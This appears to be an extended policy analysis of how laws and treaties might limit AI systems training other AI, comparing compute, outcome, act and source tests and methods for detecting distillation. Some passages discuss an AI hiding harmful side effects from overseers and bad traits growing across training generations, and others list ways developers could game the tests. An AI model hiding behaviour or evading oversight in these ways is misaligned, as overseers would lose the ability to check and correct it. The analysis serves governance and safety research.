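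Bad intentions are harder to check for than wrong answers. Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned itself. If good people each operate one small element of a computer and none can see what the program is doing, their goodness doesn't affect what it does. Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. He hoped to start with weak models free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if capability can grow without that kind of optimisation.

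A simpler loop, with no overseer and no splitting of tasks, gives some evidence on whether bad traits grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on the output of the one before. When every generation restarted from the original model and learned by imitation, the trait usually persisted or faded. In tests with free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

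The growth was also fragile. In one set of runs, superstitious optimism grew when the first generation had trained on 24 examples but almost vanished with 26. The models in which it grew ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

Preference training gave a more worrying result. Roe and colleagues started each generation from the previous one's weights and trained it to prefer the previous generation's answers to the original model's. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, and the text stayed fairly coherent in many runs. Starting each generation from the original model instead mostly prevented this growth.

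These results favour a version of iterated amplification that uses imitation and starts each round from the original model. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the combined system and training the model to maximise it. Training on a learned reward is closer to the setting in which traits grew. However, Roe and colleagues always favoured the latest model's answers, whereas an attentive overseer could reject a trait once it became noticeable.

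### Whether the copy is as trustworthy as the original

The overseer of a transit plan can read the cost estimates and the list of risks behind the combined answer, but the model trained on that answer gives only the recommendation. As the 2018 paper points out, training discards the steps the problem was split into, and the model may solve it in a totally different way. The overseer has therefore endorsed the combined system's method, but not the new model's.

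Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. He granted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. But he thought only an extremely powerful AI could imitate people that exactly, and that such an AI would already be dangerous. An imitation just good enough to fool a person could hide anything that person can't detect.

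Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a more capable overseer, assisted by AI, to inspect the weaker model's reasoning for harmful side effects, and he wanted ways to find the situations where the model was most likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard and said he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either proved impossible.

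Approval at each round would therefore offer little protection without good inspection tools. How much the model improves between approvals also matters. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 research on how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the model. Frequent approvals would keep that gap small, as long as the overseer's AI assistants were still trustworthy.

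### A safety exemption

If a ban ever ends, people will need a way to supervise models more capable than themselves. The 20 years that ControlAI's plan aims for would be much less useful if researchers couldn't test methods of supervision. The tests don't have to be dangerous, since the 2018 models did little more than follow cards through shuffles.

A ban could remove one obstacle to iterated amplification, which is competition from faster methods. Yudkowsky doubted that a careful developer could compete if its method was far slower than everyone else's, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal. A slowdown would matter much less if the ban also stopped the faster competitors.

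Some tools based on the idea may not need an exemption. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a method that splits a complex task into a tree of small choices, so that people without expertise can guide a model by selecting or ranking options. If those choices only guide a finished model, a ban on AI-made training signals wouldn't apply to the method.

The case against an exemption is that the same loop can be used to build more capable models. *LADDER* made large gains without a human overseer. A law that exempted the technique by name would also be easy to exploit. *SAGE-32B* (2026), for example, describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline that trains a smaller model on records of a DeepSeek model at work. The pipeline is meant to make the model better at using software tools, and the training signal comes from a stronger teacher rather than from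 an overseer who splits up questions.

Developers also have a long record of turning multi-part systems into single, more capable models. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several cases. AlphaGo used separate networks to choose moves and to evaluate positions, and AlphaGo Zero combined them in one. Prompts that told models to reason step by step improved their answers, so OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason this way by default. In each case a single model took over work that had required several components, though not all of the cases involve imitation.

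Schiestle and Imbrie treat this as a source of progress and want governments to support the smaller companies that build such systems. One of their cases concerns safety. Researchers first steered a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals while it ran, and later developed a training method that interrupts harmful output. Training can therefore build a safety measure into a model, but that is a much narrower achievement than preserving an overseer's values through many rounds of growing capability.

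Iterated amplification would also be a problem for a ban if it succeeded, because it is designed to produce models far more capable than any person, which ControlAI's plan is meant to prevent. An exemption for models that capable would need strong evidence that they stay aligned, but the 2018 experiments measured only whether answers were correct.

A narrower exemption for small models would avoid most of this conflict. It could allow the loop in models well below the frontier, require a person to approve each new version, and end once tests showed dangerous skills close to those of the best existing models. Researchers could then study whether bad traits survive many rounds of amplification and distillation. They could also approximate human supervision of a model more capable than any person by having people who know little about a subject oversee a model that knows much more, though this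 wouldn't test such supervision directly.

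## Counting the teacher's computation

An exemption for small models needs a measure of size, and regulators already commonly use the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. A compute test applies this measure to AI-trained AI by adding up the operations spent on the student, with or without the teacher's, and comparing the total with a limit. Nobody has to decide whether the student is better than its teacher, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but chose computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

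### One student, three totals

A model uses about two operations per weight to read or write a token. Training uses about six, because it also involves computing how to change each weight. Training a model with P weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6·P·D operations, and writing D tokens takes about 2·P·D.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 14 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 400 billion weights, itself trained on 15 trillion tokens, generated one trillion of the student's tokens.

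- Student's training: 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³
- Teacher's writing: 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³
- Teacher's training: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposed international agreements, whose limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Existing laws set thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in New York and California, but these trigger duties for developers rather than bans.

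| Operations counted | Total | Over 10²⁴? | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? | Over 10²⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 8.4 × 10²³ | No | No | No | No |
| Student's training and teacher's writing | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both of those and teacher's training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These formulas assume that a model uses all its weights for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them. If the teacher used 20 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, the second total would fall to 8.8 × 10²³ and the third to 2.7 × 10²⁴. Each would then be below a threshold it exceeds in the table.

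### What each rule counts

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the broadest count. It covers every computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation. If another model supplied some of the data, that model's computation counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. For a distilled model, Aguirre explicitly adds the computation used to train the larger model to that used to train the student. He would require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ operations and would prohibit those above 10²⁷. The example student, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would be legal but would have to be registered.

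The European Union counts much less of the teacher's computation. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must count the operations used to generate private synthetic data, even data it then discards. If a teacher writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The operations used to train the teacher or a reward model don't count. The guidelines also exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. The Commission says its list of exemptions may change, and CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a civil-society summary, notes that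 the guidelines are not legally binding.

The example student has a total of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations under these guidelines, well below the threshold of 10²⁵. But if the teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best trillion, the writing would take 8 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to 8.8 × 10²⁴. Because the guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, it would be unclear whether the student was above or below the threshold. If the developer published everything the teacher wrote, the total would apparently drop to 8.4 × 10²³, even though the student would be the same.

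*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that synthetic data should be left out of the count because a whole generated dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training mix. In the Commission's example, the developer needed all 100 samples to find the 10 good ones, which answers this objection fairly well. The objection is stronger for a dataset that a developer abandons, but the guidelines already exempt failed experiments.

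Neither Aguirre nor the Commission counts computation that contributed to a model only through human judgement. The Commission leaves out research whose only contribution was the lessons people learned from it, and Aguirre leaves out trial models that people discarded. If a person picks the best of 20 trained models, Aguirre counts only that one, but if a judge model picks it, all 20 presumably count. His compute test therefore still depends partly on whether a person or a model made the choice.

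### New York's abandoned distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), which the legislature passed that June, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier Senate text had no minimum cost for distilled models, so it would have covered even very small ones.

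This clause gave the student its teacher's legal status rather than adding the teacher's operations to the student's. The example teacher used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so its student would not have qualified. Even with a frontier teacher, the student would probably have cost too little to qualify. Its training would take about 470,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, or $1.4 million at an assumed $3 an hour. The bill counted only the final training run, which excluded the cost of the teacher's writing.

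The bill also reintroduced a comparison of models' capabilities, which a compute test is supposed to avoid. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that a much weaker student didn't meet the definition. The definition also excluded a teacher the same size as its student, and probably a judge model that only supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

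The distillation clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended law on 27 March 2026 that removed it and the cost thresholds, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law applies from 1 January 2027 and uses nearly the same definition as California's. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

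A company therefore has to count the computation behind a frontier model if it fine-tunes that model, but not if it trains a new model on the frontier model's answers. Similarly, the European guidelines require a developer to count the training behind any weights it reuses, but not the training behind a teacher it imitates. Under either set of rules, a developer can reduce its total by distilling a model instead of modifying it.

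### How the MIRI limits apply to students

The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³, and would require approval for any run above 10²². It counts only computation that adjusts a model's weights, so it leaves out the computation the teacher uses to write training data. The example student, at 8.4 × 10²³ operations, could go ahead with approval. Scher and colleagues address data generation through their list of permitted techniques, which applies to runs above 10²². Inspectors would also see the training data, so they could refuse a run that relied too heavily on a strong teacher.

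Distillation into an existing model can fall below all these limits. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen student of DeepSeek's R1, a single pass through the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of training data took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

One pass uses about an eighth of the computation that requires approval, so even several passes could be run without approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, so one pass would take those chips less than a day.

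Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft would stop anyone from training another R1 from scratch, but people could keep using the existing one as a teacher. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to stop people from using those with public weights. The draft's compute limits would not cover this distillation, though its research restrictions might cover some of it.

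### One teacher with many students

Counting the teacher's training closes that gap but makes the total a poor guide to what the student can do. In the main example, the teacher's training accounts for 96% of the largest total. A student with 1 billion weights, trained on the same text, would have a total of 3.7 × 10²⁵, almost the same as the 14-billion-weight student's 3.8 × 10²⁵. The smaller student would have to be registered under Aguirre's plan even if it could do little more than correct spelling. Drafters who wanted to exempt ordinary compression would need a separate rule.

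If the teacher had 100 students, its training would count 100 times. This may be reasonable, because the limit is meant to show what each model might be able to do, and any of the students could be dangerous. But it could create a lot of work for regulators. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and warns that numbers like these could strain governments' ability to enforce their rules. If each of those models taught ten otherwise exempt students, regulators would have 1,650 more models to oversee.

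Dividing the teacher's training among its students would avoid the repetition but would be easy to exploit. Each student's total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵ with four students, but 8.8 × 10²⁴ with five, which is below the registration threshold. A developer could train extra students with little compute just to lower the total for the one it wanted. Counting the teacher in full is cruder but much harder to manipulate.

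### Secret figures and long chains

The developer of a student model often can't do the calculation, because companies rarely disclose how large their commercial models are or how much text they trained on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regulatory regime has an independent technical way to verify the training computation that developers report, or to confirm that they haven't used distillation to get around a threshold.

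Aguirre's register could help, since it would already hold a figure for any teacher above 10²⁵ operations. The regulator could add that figure to the student's total without revealing anything else about the teacher. For a teacher with no figure on record, it could assume 10²⁵ unless the developer showed otherwise. This would give companies a reason to disclose, though a small developer might have to give up a harmless teacher whose owner refused to disclose its figure.

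It is also unclear how far back to count. Under Aguirre's definition, K2-Horizon's total would include computation from the two Llama models behind one of its web filters, because different ratings from them could have changed the training data. It would also include computation from any chatbot whose answers appeared on the web pages in that data. If regulators applied this definition strictly, almost every new model would exceed 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

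Aguirre proposes stopping the count where a person has significantly changed the input, but he doesn't define "significantly", so it is unclear whether tidying up a chatbot's answer before posting it would be enough. A developer might also pay people to edit synthetic data mainly to reset the count.

A simpler rule would count the training of direct teachers but not of their teachers. A developer could get around it with an intermediary. Suppose the 400-billion-weight teacher trains a 14-billion-weight model, which writes the trillion tokens for a student of the same size. The count would include only the two small models and the intermediary's writing, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It would leave out the large teacher's 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, although some of that teacher's ability might reach the student.

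Counting the whole chain has the opposite problem, because the total grows whether or not the models improve. If models the size of the example student each trained the next from scratch, the twelfth model's total would exceed 10²⁵ operations even if that model was no better than the first.

### Cheap contributions

Some of the most influential contributions take very little computation. A filter with 100 million weights could process the K2 team's 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.2% of the computation used to train the example student, and could determine which pages the student learned from. Preference labels take even less. A judge with 400 billion weights, reading 1,000 tokens per label, could produce as many labels as Constitutional AI used for harmlessness with about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

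AI feedback would add very little to the total under a rule that counts only the computation the judge does for the student. If the rule also counted the judge's training, a single label would add 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Drafters could exempt models that supplied less than, say, 1% of the training text, but that would exempt every judge and filter that writes no text.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that compute thresholds are still useful for a first screening of models during training, though not for governing them afterwards. Under such a scheme, a high total would lead to tests rather than an automatic ban. Counting all of the teacher's computation toward the student's total suits this purpose reasonably well, because tests could quickly clear a harmless model that runs on a phone. Counting only the student's training is riskier, because a model like R1's 32-billion-weight student could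 pass the screening untested.

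## Comparing the tests on the same cases

The act, outcome, source and compute tests often give different results for the same training run. A strict act test forbids a run if any model, including an earlier version of the student, supplied or selected part of the training signal. The outcome test forbids it if the student scores higher on average than its teacher. The source test forbids it if a model's judgement, with no outside check, determined what the student learned. For the compute test, suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and each student is the 14-billion-weight model from the earlier calculation, which takes 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train.

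| Case | Act test | Outcome test | Source test | Compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing a model for cheaper use | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the teacher's writing counts |
| A weaker firm distilling a stronger firm's model | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed unless the teacher's training counts |
| Filtering web text with an older model | Forbidden | Contested | Contested | Allowed unless the count goes back to the models behind the filter |
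| Self-written solutions checked by a proof checker | Forbidden | Contested | Allowed | Allowed |
| Preference labels from a same-size model | Forbidden | Contested | Forbidden | Allowed unless a separate judge's training counts |
| A strong student with a weak teacher | Forbidden | Forbidden | Contested | Allowed |
| Iterated amplification | Forbidden | Contested | Contested | Contested |

The act test gives the same answer in all seven cases, so it doesn't distinguish a cheap copy of a chatbot from a loop meant to produce superhuman models. The compute test is stricter on compression than on the weaker firm only because compression uses more text. A 400-billion-weight teacher that writes a trillion tokens for the compressed model exceeds the limit. The weaker firm might need only 6.4 billion tokens, the estimated size of R1's fine-tuning set, and the same teacher would need about 5 × 10²¹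 operations to write them.

The outcome test works poorly for filters. Any language model trained on web pages that a classifier selected will surpass the classifier, which can only score pages. The test therefore forbids nearly every modern model unless the drafters say that a filter isn't a teacher. The source test is unclear here because people wrote the pages but a model chose them.

In the proof checker case, the result of the outcome test depends on whether the teacher is the previous version alone or that version with many attempts and a checker. Under the source test, the run is allowed if people wrote the formal problem statements, but doubtful if a model translated them. Under the compute test, the run can use up to about 1.4 trillion tokens of practice, counting both writing the attempts and training on them.

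When the model that labels preferences is the same size as the model being trained, the result of the outcome test depends on what the evaluators measure. Google's student beat the model that labelled its answers in 66% of dialogue comparisons, while the self-rewarding Llama got worse at school mathematics.

In the case of the strong student with a weak teacher, the result of a source test depends on its wording. A rule about what supplied the fine-tuning signal would forbid the run, because the only signal is the weak model's labels. The run would be allowed under a rule about where the student's ability came from, since most of it came from pretraining on human text.

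In iterated amplification, a person splits the questions and a model answers the parts, so neither is clearly the source. If every round trains a new model from random weights and earlier rounds count towards the total, the second model exceeds the compute limit, with a total of 1.7 × 10²⁴. The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It has the same limits as the MIRI agreement, but its *Article IV* might permit this training, because the Executive Council can authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations by a two-thirds vote.

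### Whether anyone has proposed an outcome test

Nobody appears to have proposed outright that one AI may train another as long as the student doesn't surpass its teacher, but two sources imply it. Miotti justifies ControlAI's condition on the grounds that AIs could improve each other past any limit. Toner (2026) told the Senate that distillation uses a more advanced model's outputs to improve a less advanced one, but her definition describes the student before training and doesn't require it to stay less advanced.

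The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary European code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, contains the closest equivalent in an official text. It eases some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, such as the duty to bring in independent evaluators. To qualify, the model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on all the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

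*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models that a developer trains together and releases at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, Sonnet can benefit from the clause.

The Code only eases duties, and its reference model doesn't have to be the teacher. But the developer must know a lot about the reference model, including its architecture, abilities and safeguards. The Code treats this requirement as met for the developer's own models. A firm that distils a rival's closed model has only that model's answers, so it would struggle to use it as a reference. The clause therefore separates a firm compressing its own model from a weaker firm distilling a rival's, which a plain outcome test can't do.

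In June 2026, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard proposed stopping only the lab with the top-ranked model from using that model for work on frontier AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He accused Anthropic of using its own top model for frontier research.

Howard does not want a slowdown himself. He would rather open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible".

Howard's rule would restrict the lab that owns the best teacher model, while an outcome test limits how capable the student model can become. Suppose lab A's model scores 100 and lab B's scores 95. Lab B uses A's model as a teacher and judge, and its next model scores 103. Howard's rule allows this, then bars B from using its new model for frontier work but lets A use it. The frontier rises each time a different lab takes the lead. An outcome test would have stopped B at 100, though it would also have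 let A keep using its model to teach weaker students.

### Merits and faults

An outcome test exempts ordinary compression, including products like Gemini Flash, and applies mainly to student models that could be stronger teachers in the next round. It also adjusts as models improve, unlike a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their upper limit may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

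But a weak student model can hide how capable its trainer is. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent tries to improve a small open-weight model. Clark reports that the top score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026. Locus, a system from the startup Intology, later reached 44.7% using Claude Opus 5, close to the human baseline of 51.1%. An outcome test would allow all of this because the small models remain far weaker than the agents that train them. Yet the agents are getting better at training models, which is the skill that a ban on AI improving AI is meant to restrict.

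Comparing a student with its teacher also gives a late result, because a developer can't know whether the student has surpassed the teacher until the student exists, and by then someone can copy the weights. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a stronger version of this objection to bans on whatever could cause human extinction, since nobody would be left to enforce them afterward. It recommends precise limits on what comes before the harm, as in nuclear treaties, which use quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium. A limit based on comparing student and teacher also applies before a model has harmed anyone, but it is much less precise than a limit on plutonium by weight.

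The delay in getting results from an outcome test also matters to rivals. Clark describes a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms are racing and each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. An outcome test can't confirm that a rival's current run is harmless until the run has produced something to test.

Developers could also choose teacher models that help the student pass. If the student must not surpass its best teacher, a developer can raise the limit by adding a few pages of text from the strongest model on the market. If the student must not surpass even one of its teachers, a single weak filter or labeller makes almost every student illegal. Drafters could ignore teachers that supplied only a small share of the text, but the test would then also ignore any model used only as a judge, because judges supply no text.

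A developer could also get flattering test results by choosing tests on which the teacher excels, or by training the student to decline questions it could answer. Another way is to combine two specialist teachers, because the student may do whole tasks better than either teacher without beating either one at its specialty.

### Repairing the outcome test

Comparing the student with the best existing model would remove the problem of choosing a teacher. The AI Act already uses a similar baseline, defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That definition covers a model that only equals the leader, while an outcome test would allow such a model.

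This repair has drawbacks. A company may be keeping the best model secret, and any legal advance, such as one made with human data alone, would raise the ceiling for everybody. A weaker firm could also use distillation to catch up with the best models. Regulators could keep the ceiling from rising by counting only models that existed on a fixed date, but the test would then be an ordinary capability limit that no longer depended on the teacher.

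For dangerous skills, a better baseline might be the best model that anyone can download. Sokhansanj suggests that a US government institute study whether such models already provide the same help as distilled ones. Kimi K3 would have failed such a test on cyberattacks, because no other downloadable model did as well.

Testing the student during training would give evaluators results sooner. Article IV would let the treaty's inspectors request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and pause training if the model shows worrying abilities. But frequent testing creates false alarms. If student and teacher were equally good and evaluators ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The real figure would be lower because successive checkpoints resemble each other. Unfinished models may also score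 badly because they haven't yet learned to follow instructions, so a low score halfway through training would be only weak reassurance.

Another fix would make the developer prove that the student is no better than its teacher. If both models get about half the questions right, the developer could prove this at the 5% level only if the student scored about 3.7 percentage points below its teacher on a test of 1,000 questions, or nearly 12 points below on a test of 100. Developers would therefore want long, precise tests, whereas imprecise tests help them when the regulator has to prove that the student is better. The rule would need to allow a small margin, because otherwise a student exactly as good as its teacher would almost never pass.

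If each student is allowed to be one point better than its teacher, ten generations could gain ten points. The Code seems to prevent this accumulation, because a reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, which rules out a student that skipped part of it.

An inspector applying an outcome test would need access to both models, their results on each question, and the budgets and tools used in testing. Getting these for a rival's closed model would require the rival's cooperation. The inspector would also need the version of the student with the fewest safeguards, since a model may refuse tasks it can do. Under the Code, evaluators should work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as likely misusers would. It describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so testing at every checkpoint would be slow.

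### The act test and detecting a teacher

An act test can be applied before training starts, without measuring capability. Its main weakness is that a strict version covers everything in the table, while a softer one depends on a vague phrase like "major role". starship006 (2024), who thought no such line would work, wanted a less burdensome plan built around control evaluations, which test whether people can keep an AI system in check even if it works against them. A list of covered practices would be clearer than "major role" and could exempt filters on human writing, but someone would have to update it as methods changed.

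An inspector would need to know which models took part, and the finished student may not reveal this. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tested whether it does. They gave public prompts to several candidate teachers and measured how well the student predicted each candidate's answers. They then compared the student with an earlier version of itself:

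score = earlier version's loss − student's loss

Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 0.90 on teacher A's answers and 0.55 on teacher B's, and the student has losses of 0.60 and 0.50. The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did the earlier version. The student's loss fell by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's, which suggests that it was trained on A's answers.

The researchers trained 24 students, each with one of three teachers, and kept the 19 that had improved. Guessing among four candidates would be right 25% of the time. Using the student's loss alone, they identified the teacher for 29% of the students taught by Llama 3.3 and for none of the others. When they compared each student with its earlier version, they identified the teacher for every student.

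This works well in the simple case where one teacher supplied answers for the last stage of training. Rawat and colleagues leave cases with several teachers and several stages to future work, and a model like K2-Horizon has both. The method also needs a suitable earlier version and the probabilities that the models give to each token. A regulator could require developers to keep old checkpoints, which would cost little compared with training.

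Other methods need different evidence:

- *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights but not the teacher's.
- *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only text from the student and the candidate teachers, and names nobody if the evidence doesn't single out one candidate.
- *Poster* (2026) describes an audit that relies on the teacher owner's logs of what the suspected company asked.

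A teacher's owner can also plant a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged about 80% of the texts written by students of watermarked teachers, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% of texts by students of the same teachers without watermarks. A few dozen texts would easily be enough to tell such students apart. But the owner must add the watermark before distillation, and *Watermark Basins* (2026) lists ways to weaken such evidence, including rewriting the teacher's text before training on it.

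All of these methods look for traces of the teacher's answers, so they are poorly suited to detecting a model that was used only to score answers or reject pages. To find those uses, the inspector would need the developer's data records, reward code and bills for other companies' models, along with interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

### The source and compute tests

The source test forbids the compressed chatbot but allows self-training with a proof checker, so it suits a rule about reliability better than a ban on growth. If the test accepted only checks that can detect the teacher's mistakes, it would settle some of the doubtful cases.

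An inspector could test the check directly by running deliberately wrong solutions through it. If none of 300 passes, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar errors would pass. The errors would have to include the kinds that the teacher tends to make, because a check written by the teacher may miss those. The inspector would also need to know who wrote the problems and reference answers, and what data any judge was trained on.

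A compute test is the easiest to apply in advance but the least informative about the student. Scher and colleagues estimate that training GPT-OSS-120B, K2-Horizon's main teacher, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Their limit would therefore stop anyone from training it again but, as with R1, would still allow existing copies to be used as teachers. Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total helps, but the test then also covers students that can do almost nothing.

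Article IV, for example, would require the developer of a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to hand over all training code and an estimate of its total operations, and to give inspectors supervised access to all the data. The run could go ahead if the inspectors neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. To catch undeclared runs, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The code and data would also reveal many of the teachers and checks, so the same inspection could provide evidence for the act and source tests.

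### Combining the tests

Any run that fails the outcome test also fails the act test, because a student must have a teacher to surpass it. A rule that forbids only runs that fail both tests is therefore equivalent to the outcome test, and a rule that forbids runs that fail either one is equivalent to the act test.

Adding a compute limit is more useful, because regulators could then ignore small experiments such as early work on iterated amplification. Scher and colleagues combine their compute limits with restrictions on research, so that developers can't find ways to get more from the same computation. Article VIII of the companion treaty to *If Anyone Builds It* also restricts research into training methods designed for widely available hardware, because such methods would make the compute limits harder to enforce. Neither restriction clearly covers someone who uses a known method to distil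 an existing model.

That person's run could easily fall below 10²² operations. A compute screen would catch more such runs if it counted the pretraining of the weights the student started from, as the European guidelines do. The total for a fine-tuned 32-billion-weight model would then include most of the compute used to make it, though not the teacher's training. Students above the threshold could then be compared, in a capability test, with a model that regulators had already assessed.

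Even this combination does not show who runs the process, because none of the four tests measures human involvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* sorts 1,250 papers by what each system improves and by how involved people remain. A person who compresses a model with a fixed recipe and an agent that invents its own recipe could use the same teacher, check and amount of computation and produce equally weak students. The PostTrainBench agents are much closer to the second case. A rule meant to cover them would need something like the British draft's clause on material autonomy. The inspector would need the agent's logs and a record of which changes a person approved before they took effect.
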